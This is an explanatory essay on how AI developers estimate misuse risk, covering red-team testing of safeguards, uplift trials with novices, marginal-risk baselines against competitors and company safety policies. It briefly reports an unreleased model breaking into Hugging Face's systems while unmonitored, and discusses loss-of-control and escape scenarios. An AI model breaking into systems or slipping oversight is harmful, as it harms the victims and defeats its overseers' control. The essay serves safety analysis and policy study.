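Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed public example of a misuse safety case in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*. Some of them work at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents the example as one possible approach.

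The example concerns an imaginary developer whose chatbot, without safeguards, could help a novice cause large-scale harm. A novice here is someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. An attempt counts only if the novice works on it for more than two weeks.

The developer first measures how much effort it takes to get past the safeguards. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represent what a novice would need to ask. A red team, a group of people paid to defeat the safeguards, then tries to get useful answers. Graders score each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the unprotected model's answer). Each red team member's results form a curve that relates hours spent to requests fulfilled.

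Account bans would interrupt this test, so the developer leaves the testers' accounts open and adds the delay each ban would have caused. A separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account. To keep the estimate cautious, the testers should be more skilled than novices and earn more when they succeed. They shouldn't own shares in the company, because that would give them a reason to fail.

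The developer then converts effort into risk with the formula

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the number of attempts a year, D is the damage from a successful one, p(t) is the chance of success for someone who spends time t, and f(t) describes how long different people are willing to spend. The integral is the average chance of success across everyone who tries.

The formula represents safeguards as a delay. A novice might need w weeks of work with the unprotected model to reach a certain chance of success, and e weeks to get past the safeguards. Reaching the same chance with the safeguards in place then takes w + e weeks, and some people will give up before then.

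The baseline enters in the last step:

uplift = R(protected chatbot) − R(no chatbot)

The paper's formula for the no-chatbot case uses the success curve of the unprotected model. This must be a misprint, because with that curve the uplift could never be above zero.

In an invented example, half of the novices give up after 10 weeks and the other half after 20. The safeguards double the time everything takes, so a novice gets as far in 20 weeks with the protected chatbot as in 10 weeks with the unprotected one.

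| Time before giving up | Chance of success with the internet only | With the unprotected chatbot | With the protected chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 weeks | 1% | 4% | 2% |
| 20 weeks | 3% | 8% | 4% |
| Average | 2% | 6% | 3% |

If 100 people try each year, the expected number of successes is 2 with the internet only, 6 with the unprotected chatbot and 3 with the protected one.

Clymer and colleagues word the main claim in two ways, and the difference can change the verdict. In one place they claim that the chatbot "does not pose risk above a certain level", and elsewhere that it does not *increase* risk above a threshold. Suppose the limit is 2.5 successful attacks a year, and 3 occur with the chatbot, 2 of which would happen anyway. The chatbot fails if the limit applies to total risk, but passes if it applies to added risk, which is only 1 attack a year.

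The formula can also underestimate risk when safeguards are very strong. If they made everything take ten times as long, the average chance of success in the example would be 0.6%, below the 2% for people with no chatbot. The calculation assumes that novices keep making the same requests however long it takes. In practice, they would probably give up on the chatbot and go back to the internet, so an assessor should not let the estimate fall much below 2%.

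Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of their assumptions are false, but argue that a developer can compensate by choosing cautious values. One assumption is that the number of attempts is fixed. If the chatbot encouraged another 50 people to try, the expected number of successes would be 4.5, more than double the internet level, even though each person's chance was still 3%. The model also treats attempts as independent, although one person who defeats the safeguards may tell others how.

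For this reason the developer keeps testing after release and promises to correct any problem within a month. Clymer and colleagues simulated a sudden and complete failure of the safeguards. With their example settings, the risk took three months to pass the limit, because novices needed time to use the help. A month would be too slow for attacks that take only days, a problem they leave unsolved. The continued testing answers part of the criticism from Feakins and colleagues, but the example still begins with a finished model.

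### Three comparisons from the same test

The averages in the example allow three comparisons, each of which suits a different decision.

| Comparison | Chance of success | Difference | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected chatbot with unprotected chatbot | 3% and 6% | 3 points lower, down 50% | Whether the safeguards are worth having |
| Unprotected chatbot with internet only | 6% and 2% | 4 points higher, up 200% | How much to spend on preventing theft of the model |
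| Protected chatbot with internet only | 3% and 2% | 1 point higher, up 50% | Whether to release the chatbot |

The safeguards halve the risk. They also remove 3 of the 4 points of uplift (75%) and leave the risk 50% above the level with internet access alone.

The share of uplift that the safeguards remove depends on how well people do without the chatbot, so testing the chatbot more thoroughly can't show what that share is. The safeguards reduce the risk from 6% to 3% whatever the true figure for the internet is. If that figure were 1%, they would remove 60% of the uplift and leave the risk at three times the internet level. If it were 2.5%, they would remove 86% and leave the risk 20% above the internet level.

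### Publishing results before and after safeguards

Developers can test their own models with and without safeguards, but many have published results for only one version. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) reviewed company disclosures up to early 2025. OpenAI had reported results for both versions of its o1 model. Anthropic had reported results for versions of its models that rarely refused, and Google only for a model with safeguards in place. Meta had said in one sentence that it had detected no meaningful uplift, but did not make clear which version it had tested.

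Testing a model before safeguards are added shows what could happen if someone steals it or finds a way around them. Testing it with the safeguards in place shows how well they work against the methods the testers tried. These later results set only a lower limit on the possible harm, because someone may find a better method.

Developers need both results to decide how to release a model. A model with little dangerous knowledge may be safe even if it answers every question, but in that case its developer knows that the same safeguards won't protect a more capable successor. If a model has dangerous knowledge but reliably refuses to share it, it may be safe to offer as a monitored service but not as a download.

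In *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, FAR.AI researchers (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) compared four models that are now old. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both scored 70–75% on a test of chemistry knowledge relevant to weapons. When the questions were rewritten as openly dangerous requests, GPT-4o complied with 50% of them and o1 with fewer than 15%. The knowledge test alone would make o1 look as risky as GPT-4o, and the compliance test alone would make it look like Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which also complied with fewer than 15% of the requests but scored only 45% for knowledge.

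The researchers had no access to unprotected versions, so they used the knowledge test as a substitute. The test measures how well a model answers quiz questions, which may differ from how much the model helps someone in a laboratory.

Detailed results could show attackers which model is most worth attacking, which is one reason not to publish everything. Bowen and colleagues accept that some details may have to stay private. They recommend that companies at least say publicly whether a model crossed a set threshold, and give the full results to government agencies.

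Even complete results from before and after safeguards leave out the internet baseline. Someone who knows only the 6% and the 3% in the invented example can tell that the safeguards halve the risk, but not whether people would be safer without the chatbot.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The most direct way to measure AI's uplift over the internet alone is to give AI to some novices and not to others. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment of this kind, run in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet only and 77 to use the internet plus the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without their safety classifiers.

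Most participants were undergraduates with very little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks, they had 39 four-hour sessions to complete five tasks without instruction from staff. The tasks were practising how to measure small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a virus that researchers use to carry genes, and measuring RNA. The middle three represent the core of making a virus from its genetic sequence, and the main outcome was completing all three. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

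| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 76 | 77 |
| Completed all three core tasks | 5 (6.6%) | 4 (5.2%) |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 55.3% | 68.8% |

AI made no significant difference to the main outcome. But with only nine successes, the result is consistent with anything from a 76% fall in the completion rate to a 2.6-fold rise. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% and 40%, but at the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

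Other results hint at a modest benefit. The AI group succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner on average, and a larger share of the AI group than of the comparison group reached each of 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. After seeing the data, the researchers combined all the tasks in one statistical model and estimated that the success rate on a typical task was 1.4 times as high with AI. The uncertainty range for that ratio is 0.74 to 2.62, which is consistent with no benefit.

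Detecting the small differences that matter in a safety case would take far larger trials. Researchers would need about 375 people in each group to have an 80% chance of distinguishing the 6% in the invented example from the 2%, at the usual level of statistical significance. Distinguishing the protected chatbot's 3% from 2% would take about 3,800 in each. No one is likely to run an eight-week laboratory trial on that scale, so developers will probably have to keep estimating the last percentage point of uplift with a model.

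### What the trial implies for later models

The trial compared access to the internet with access to AI models whose classifiers were off. It had no group with fully protected models, so it did not test whether safeguards work. If the mid-2025 models gave no uplift, even perfect safeguards would not have changed the completion rate. But the same safeguards could prevent a great deal of harm on a later model that is more helpful.

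Later models probably do give better help. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026), Rodriguez, Mak and Admans describe how the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND analysed the participants' conversations. The models of mid-2025 often gave wrong advice, while models from 2026 are more accurate. Bad advice was therefore probably one reason for the null result, and that reason is disappearing. However, novices may still be unable to carry out more accurate advice, and only another laboratory trial would measure whether they can.

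In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (October 2026), Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak call novices' lack of hands-on skill weak protection, because the simplest routes to misuse need only basic laboratory skills. Many people expect that lack of skill to stop novices whatever a chatbot tells them. The trial gives the paper's view some support, since more than half of the internet group learned to grow cells without a teacher, which the researchers had expected to be much harder. But about 93% of the internet group failed to complete the three core tasks, even though they had a fully equipped laboratory, which an attacker would first have to build.

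Computer-based tests are quicker to repeat when a new model appears. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) recruited 57 novices for written, multiple-choice and programming tasks. Such a study can measure whether AI helps people find the right answer, but it leaves out the manual work that most of the trial's participants failed at.

The internet baseline is changing too. Hong and colleagues had to block the AI summaries that search engines now show above their results. Someone who uses "only the internet" today gets help from AI without asking for it and can also turn to a rival chatbot or a downloadable model.

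### Estimating the risk without AI

Where a trial isn't possible, an assessor can build the baseline from past events. SaferAI, a research organisation, sets out a six-step method in Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. The assessors choose scenarios, break each one into parts, estimate the risk without AI, select tests of AI ability, ask experts how each level of ability would change the parts, and combine the answers. For misuse, the parts are

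yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Experts who first estimate the risk without AI then have to say what they think AI changes. They might decide, for instance, that it doubles the number of attackers but doesn't change their chance of success.

The baseline figures come from historical rates, incident reports and case studies, and an expert then reviews them. To check that the review was more than a formality, the researchers secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one reviewer. He objected to all three. This is encouraging, but only one reviewer was tested, once, and the false figures may have been easier to spot than an honest mistake.

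SaferAI's *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine kinds of cyberattack, from amateur phishing to espionage by governments. Current AI increased the estimated harm in seven of the nine. The calculations assume that attackers have full access to the model's abilities, so they compare the harm with an unprotected model to the harm with no AI, and don't estimate the effect of safeguards.

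The baseline rests on little data. Criminals don't publish their failures, and companies often hide successful attacks to protect their reputations. Many of the figures are also two or three years old. Few attackers were using AI then, so the figures mostly reflect attacks made without it, but security and criminal methods have since changed. As AI use spreads, assessors will find it harder to observe attacks that don't use it.

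AI appeared to reduce the harm in two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large companies. Nine human experts estimated the effect of AI for one scenario, and AI models playing the role of experts did so for the rest. The apparent reduction is partly due to these simulated experts, who tended to give narrower ranges than the baseline had. Suppose the baseline is a 90% chance of $1 million in damage and a 10% chance of $50 million, an average of $5.9 million. If a simulated expert then says that damage with AI will be between $1 million and $3 million, the average falls to about $2 million. It falls even though the typical loss has doubled, because the simulated expert left out the rare $50 million loss.

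The human experts expected a much larger increase in risk than the simulated experts did in the one scenario that both groups assessed. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions at this stage. They publish the numbers so that other experts can see where they disagree.

Errors also multiply, so if each of the four factors is twice as high as it should be, the estimated harm is 16 times too high. When the same errors affect the estimates with and without AI, they cancel out in the relative change. A claim that AI doubles the risk may therefore still hold, but a claim that total harm stays below a fixed limit would not.

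The rarity of biological attacks puts a rough upper limit on the baseline. Twenty years without a successful attack of a given kind would make an average rate above one every seven years unlikely, at 95% confidence. But the same record would fit a true rate of one attack in ten years or one in ten thousand, so a developer can't use it to tell whether a chatbot has raised the risk by half.

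## AI developers that compare their models with competitors'

If one chatbot refuses to help a novice, the novice can try a competitor's. Several AI developers therefore consider what competitors already offer when deciding how strong their own safeguards need to be. Against that baseline, a new model can appear to add almost no risk even if it makes a biological attack much more likely than before chatbots existed.

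### Reference points for marginal risk

Marginal risk is the risk that a model adds beyond a stated baseline. Absolute risk is the total.

marginal risk = absolute risk with the model − absolute risk under the baseline

*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), calls marginal risk a generally sensible measure, partly because catastrophes are too rare for anyone to estimate absolute risk well. The possible baselines it lists include the AI models of an earlier year, the developer's own previous model and a competitor's model.

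The choice of baseline matters a lot. In the previous section's invented example, a novice had a 2% chance of making a weapon with the internet alone and a 6% chance with an unprotected chatbot. The table adds invented figures between these two.

| Best tool available under the baseline | Chance of success under the baseline | Marginal risk of the new chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| No modern AI | 2% | 4 points |
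| The AI models of 2023 | 2.5% | 3.5 points |
| The developer's previous model | 4% | 2 points |
| A competitor's model | 5.5% | 0.5 points |

The absolute risk is 6% in every row, but a developer could truthfully report a marginal risk of 4 points or half a point, depending on the baseline. A reader who didn't know the baselines couldn't tell whether two developers' figures were comparable.

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* calls the first two rows "pre-AI" baselines because they exclude recent systems. A "post-AI" baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. The paper reviewed developers' safety policies and found them inconsistent about which kind of baseline they use.

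### The argument for counting competitors

A developer's safeguards cost money but prevent no harm if everyone it refuses can get the same help elsewhere. Suppose that 100 novices a year try to make a weapon, and a competitor offers an unprotected chatbot as helpful as the developer's would be without safeguards. As before, safeguards reduce the chance of success from 6% to 3%.

| Novices who would use the competitor's chatbot | Successes without the developer's chatbot | With it, protected | With it, unprotected | Prevented by the safeguards |
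|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Half | 4 | 4.5 | 6 | 1.5 |
| All | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |

In the last row the argument is correct, and the developer might do more good by spending the money on something else. But that row applies only if the competitor's model is at least as capable, and if novices know that it will help them and can easily switch to it. Williams and colleagues consider the last two conditions questionable. Someone with bad intentions may use the best-known chatbot, and running a downloaded model takes equipment and skill that many novices lack.

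The argument also assumes that two unprotected models are no more useful together than one. Williams and colleagues think this is unlikely, because models have different strengths. If a novice with both models had an 8% chance of success, removing the safeguards in the last row would lead to two more successful attacks a year.

### What can go wrong with the comparison

Before a developer weakens a safeguard because a competitor's safeguards are weaker, it has to establish that the competitor's model is dangerous, that its safeguards are in fact weaker, and that matching them wouldn't noticeably increase the total risk. Developers struggle to determine whether even their own models are dangerous. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had not yet determined whether the model had crossed the threshold for stronger protections, and it applied them as a precaution.

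A developer that is unsure whether its own model is dangerous may assume that it is, as a precaution, and add safeguards. But making the same assumption about a competitor's model gives the developer a reason to remove safeguards.

A competitor's safeguards are harder still to judge. Developers keep some of them secret, and an outsider who tests a chatbot may never notice that someone is monitoring accounts. Suppose all 100 novices would switch, and there is a 20% chance that the competitor's safeguards are as good as the developer's. If the developer wrongly believes they are worse and weakens its own, the number of successful attacks rises from 3 to 6 a year. Given the 20% chance of this mistake, the expected increase is 0.6 attacks a year. The competitor may then notice the change and weaken its own safeguards in response.

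For some harms, the argument fails even with perfect information, because the harm depends on how many people use a model. Williams and colleagues give bad health advice and encouragement of suicide as examples. Suppose two chatbots have 50 million users each. One seriously harms 1 user in 100,000, or 500 people, and the other harms 1 in a million, or 50 people. If the safer company relaxes its safeguards to match its competitor, the total rises from 550 people to 1,000, and the additional 450 are people who would not have switched to another model.

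Loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or shut down an AI system, is similar. If two models each have an independent 1% chance of causing it, the chance that at least one does is almost 2%. Williams and colleagues add that escaped models might interact and make matters worse.

Small increases can also accumulate. Once a developer releases a slightly riskier model, that model becomes part of the baseline for everyone else, so risk drifts upward as it does in a chain of medical devices, but faster. If six developers each release four models a year, and each model may be 2% riskier than the riskiest one available, risk can rise by 61% in a year. Williams and colleagues also describe a sudden increase, in which one careless developer abandons its safeguards and the others quickly follow to avoid a competitive disadvantage.

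*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines* recommends that developers state which kind of baseline they use and prepare to reduce the combined risk before it becomes unacceptable. The first recommendation takes almost no effort, but the second is much harder because no single developer controls the combined risk.

### Anthropic's policy

Anthropic's view of competitors has changed considerably since its first safety policy in 2023. That policy let the company loosen its restrictions because of a competitor only in an "extreme emergency" and in consultation with governments.

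Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks acceptable. But it contained a broader exception, which Williams and colleagues reproduce. If a competitor passed one of the policy's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards because the risk it added "would be small". Anthropic would then acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and urge the US government to regulate.

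Anthropic released a rewritten *Responsible Scaling Policy*, version 3.0, in February 2026. Version 3.4 (Anthropic, 2026), which took effect in July, separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says it can't commit to following the industry recommendations alone. It argues that if a careful developer paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research. It adds that this situation has not yet arisen.

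Anthropic describes its earlier commitment as applying regardless of what other developers did. This slightly overstates how firm the old policy was, given the exception in version 2.2. The change is still large, because a concern that used to justify an exception now shapes the whole policy.

The new policy also limits how far the baseline can move. One of its danger thresholds concerns new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses it if a well-funded team could use the model in place of a world-leading specialist whom the team would otherwise have to recruit. "Otherwise" means in a world with only the best AI models of 2023, so a competitor's release in 2026 can't make the threshold harder to reach.

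Anthropic also promises to analyse the absolute risk that remains after its safeguards, and to acknowledge when a model poses a significant absolute risk even if its marginal contribution is limited. For the table above, it would have to discuss the 6% as well as the half-point difference.

If Anthropic considers the industry's absolute risk high and relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, its policy requires it to explain how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', how the comparison affected its decision, what benefits it expects, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy normally approve risk reports. If marginal risk plays a "major role" in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, must also approve the report. The policy has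 no test for what counts as a major role.

Anthropic commits to delaying its most capable models if necessary when it has a clear lead or when all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures. Neither commitment covers a close competitor with weak safeguards, which is the situation that the argument about marginal risk concerns. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations, but it doesn't commit to doing so.

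Williams and colleagues' main objection, published before this rewrite, was that when developers measure themselves against competitors, the least responsible one effectively sets the standard. That objection applies more strongly now. Anthropic defines marginal risk analysis as a comparison with the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". Anthropic may be unable to avoid those risks alone, and every other developer can say the same about its own competitors, but together they could avoid them. Anthropic accepts that this is a collective action problem, and says the best solution is probably for outside bodies to decide whether each developer's case for safety is good enough.

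### OpenAI's and Google's policies

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has had a section on marginal risk since April 2025. It applies if OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a model with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then adjust its own safeguards if it judges that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledges the change publicly, and keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the section soon after OpenAI introduced it.

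The third condition stops OpenAI from becoming the least protective developer, but it is a weak limit if the competitor is very careless. If the competitor blocks 10% of dangerous requests, OpenAI could meet the condition by blocking 11%. The first condition has to provide most of the protection, and it depends on OpenAI's own estimate of total risk.

OpenAI also considers competitors in its routine decisions. When its safety advisory group judges whether the safeguards for a release are sufficient, it takes into account the "baseline risk from other deployments". The framework applies the three conditions to a formal reduction in safeguards but not to this earlier judgement.

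OpenAI plans to revise the framework. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) responds to an incident in which one of the company's unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's monitoring was not running on that model because the company had underestimated it. OpenAI now estimates that its new monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. Developers care whether competitors do the same because monitoring takes so much computing power, but a break-in harms its victim just as much when another company's model could also have done it.

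OpenAI uses a fixed baseline in its separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet Californian and European law. A model reaches the second of three tiers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk if it gives novices meaningfully more help in creating known biological or chemical threats than they would get from unlimited access to the tools available in 2021.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses both kinds of baseline. Google compares a model with a world without generative AI to decide whether the model has reached a dangerous level of capability for misuse. It may consider other publicly available models when deciding whether the risk that remains after safeguards is acceptable. Google reasons that releasing its own model probably adds little risk if those models are similarly capable and have few safeguards.

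Google doesn't list competitors' models among the factors for judging deployment safeguards against risks from misaligned models, or from models that speed up AI research. This is consistent with the point that such risks add up across models. Google may still consider competitors when it decides how well to protect these models from theft.

| Developer | Baseline for a danger threshold | How competitors' models can count |
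|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The best AI models of 2023, for new chemical and biological weapons | As part of the case for going ahead, with board and trust approval if they play a major role |
| OpenAI | The tools of 2021, for novices making known biological or chemical threats | As a reason for weaker safeguards, under three conditions, and as a factor in routine decisions |
| Google | No generative AI, for misuse | As a factor in accepting the remaining misuse risk |

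All three companies measure at least some dangers against an old or AI-free baseline, and may then use a current baseline to decide how to respond. For example, the chatbot in the first table could cross a danger threshold because it raises the risk 4 points above the level without AI. Its developer could still release it with weak safeguards because it raises the risk only half a point above the level with a competitor's model.

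### The European rule on "similarly safe" models

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025), which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, contains a stricter comparison. A developer may treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" for a particular risk, such as help with biological weapons, if the new model compares well with a safe reference model.

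The reference model must either have been found to have acceptable risks in the code's full risk assessment or have been on the market before the code was published. The developer must also know enough about the model's design, abilities and safeguards, and have no other good reason to think its risks are unacceptable. Under the code, a developer counts as knowing enough about its own models. Developers will rarely know a competitor's closed model that well, so the reference will usually be one of their own earlier models.

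The developer then has to show that

- it foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm
- the new model scores no higher than the reference on relevant quick benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin
- no known difference in design, abilities or safeguards is likely to increase the risk.

A developer that can show all this doesn't need to get independent evaluators to test the model for that risk before release, or give such evaluators free access to it afterwards. The developer must still do its own assessment of the model and report to the EU's AI Office.

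This rule avoids the worst problem with using competitors as a baseline, because a reckless company's model doesn't qualify as a reference just by being available. One weakness is that models that were on sale before the code can serve as references without having passed its assessment, much as medical devices from before 1976 could serve as predicates for clearing new ones. Negligible differences could also add up from one reference model to the next, unless developers compare every new model with the same fully assessed one.

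The code is more lenient about protection against theft, lifting the security requirements for a model that is less capable than one anyone can already download, since a thief would gain little by stealing it. Williams and colleagues accept that this appears to permit comparison with open models for security, but find it less clear whether developers may use competitors' models as a baseline for other safety measures.

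### The railway principle

European railways have long used a comparative rule called GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good". A new system must not be more dangerous overall than the existing state of the art, but one risk may rise if others fall by at least as much. For example, if an existing metro line causes 2 deaths in collisions and 1 at the platform doors over some period, a new line that would cause 1 death in collisions and 1.5 at the platform doors over the same period is acceptable, because the total falls from 3 to 2.5.

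GAMAB is closer to the European rule on similarly safe models than to the developers' clauses on competitors, because it requires a railway engineer to match the safety of an accepted system whose accident record is known. A developer that uses a competitor's model as its baseline may be comparing its own model with the most dangerous one on the market, and it knows little about that model. Williams and colleagues point out that this would seem strange in aviation, where no regulator would let an airline relax its safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers.

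A new AI model usually joins the ones already available, so it can increase the total number of people harmed even if it is just as safe as the last one. A new metro line, by contrast, often replaces an older one or takes passengers from it, so total deaths needn't rise if the new line is no more dangerous per journey.

### How fast the baseline moves

Open-weight models matter most for a competitor baseline. Anyone can download and run them, modify them and remove their safeguards, and the developer can't withdraw the model or ban an account.

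How fast such a baseline moves depends on how long open-weight models take to match the best closed ones.

Suppose that a closed model's safeguards prevent three attacks a year when no equivalent model is available, and that every attacker switches as soon as an open-weight model catches up. The safeguards then prevent a total of 0.75 attacks if the lag is three months and 1.75 if it is seven, and none after the open-weight model catches up. If the baseline is fixed at 2023 models, the closed model is still rated as dangerous as it was on the day of its release.

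The example probably exaggerates how quickly safeguards lose their value. Attackers don't all switch at once, and general benchmarks may not reflect how useful a model is for making weapons. A delay of a few months is also valuable if it gives software companies time to fix the flaws that a new model can find. And the newest closed models stay ahead of open ones, so the argument applies mainly to models that have been available for a while.

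The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes the choice between fixed and moving baselines as a trade-off. A fixed baseline is clear and consistent, but it could hold back a developer whose competitors use weaker safeguards. It also gets harder to measure as AI spreads. By 2030 it may be difficult to recruit a comparison group of people who have never learned anything from a chatbot.

### Whether one developer's share is small

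A developer might argue that it contributes only a small part of the total risk because many others are building similar models. Whether this is true depends on how the risks combine.

If ten developers each have an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a year, the total chance is about 9.6%. Without one of them, it is about 8.6%. Each developer's share is therefore roughly a tenth of the total, which is hardly negligible. Almost everyone would call a 10% risk unacceptable, and splitting it among ten companies doesn't make it acceptable. Only a few companies build the most capable models, so the risk may be split among fewer than ten.

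The shares shrink if the risks are correlated. Developers use similar methods, so a flaw in one company's training may well exist in the others' too. In the extreme case where all ten systems fail together or not at all, removing one developer does not change the overall risk.

They also shrink when the total risk is very high. Suppose each developer has an 80% chance of building a system powerful enough to cause a global catastrophe, the first such system decides the outcome, and there is a 90% chance that nobody can control that system.

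| Number of developers | Chance of catastrophe | Added by the last developer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72% | 72 points |
| 2 | 86.4% | 14.4 points |
| 3 | 89.3% | 2.9 points |

Each of the three developers can truthfully say that the risk would fall by only 2.9 percentage points if it alone stopped. Those three reductions add up to less than 9 points of the 89% risk. The developers create the rest jointly, so comparisons that remove one developer at a time don't measure it. A government that could stop all three could remove the full 89 points.

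According to Williams and colleagues, a model met the critical threshold in Meta's February 2025 framework only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without "this particular model". On a literal reading, if two models could each enable the same attack, neither would meet the threshold.

Courts have faced the same problem in asbestos cases. Williams and colleagues imagine a worker who was exposed at five mines, when exposure at any two was enough to cause cancer. Each mine's owner could say that the worker would have fallen ill without the exposure at that mine. Courts in some jurisdictions would hold all five owners liable. Williams and colleagues suggest that AI developers could face similar claims, though they don't attempt a full legal analysis.

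A developer can also reply that its marginal contribution to the risk is negative, because it is more careful than the others. If the third developer's system in the example would escape control only 50% of the time, and each of the three is equally likely to be first, the chance of catastrophe is about 76%, compared with 86% if the careful developer had stayed out. Its participation lowers the risk by 10 points, provided it doesn't make the others move faster or take more risks.

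This is close to Anthropic's reason for not pausing alone, and it can be a good one, but it depends on the developer staying safer than its competitors. If the third developer relaxes its safeguards until its system is as likely to escape control as its competitors' systems, the developer raises the risk by 2.9 points instead of lowering it by 10.
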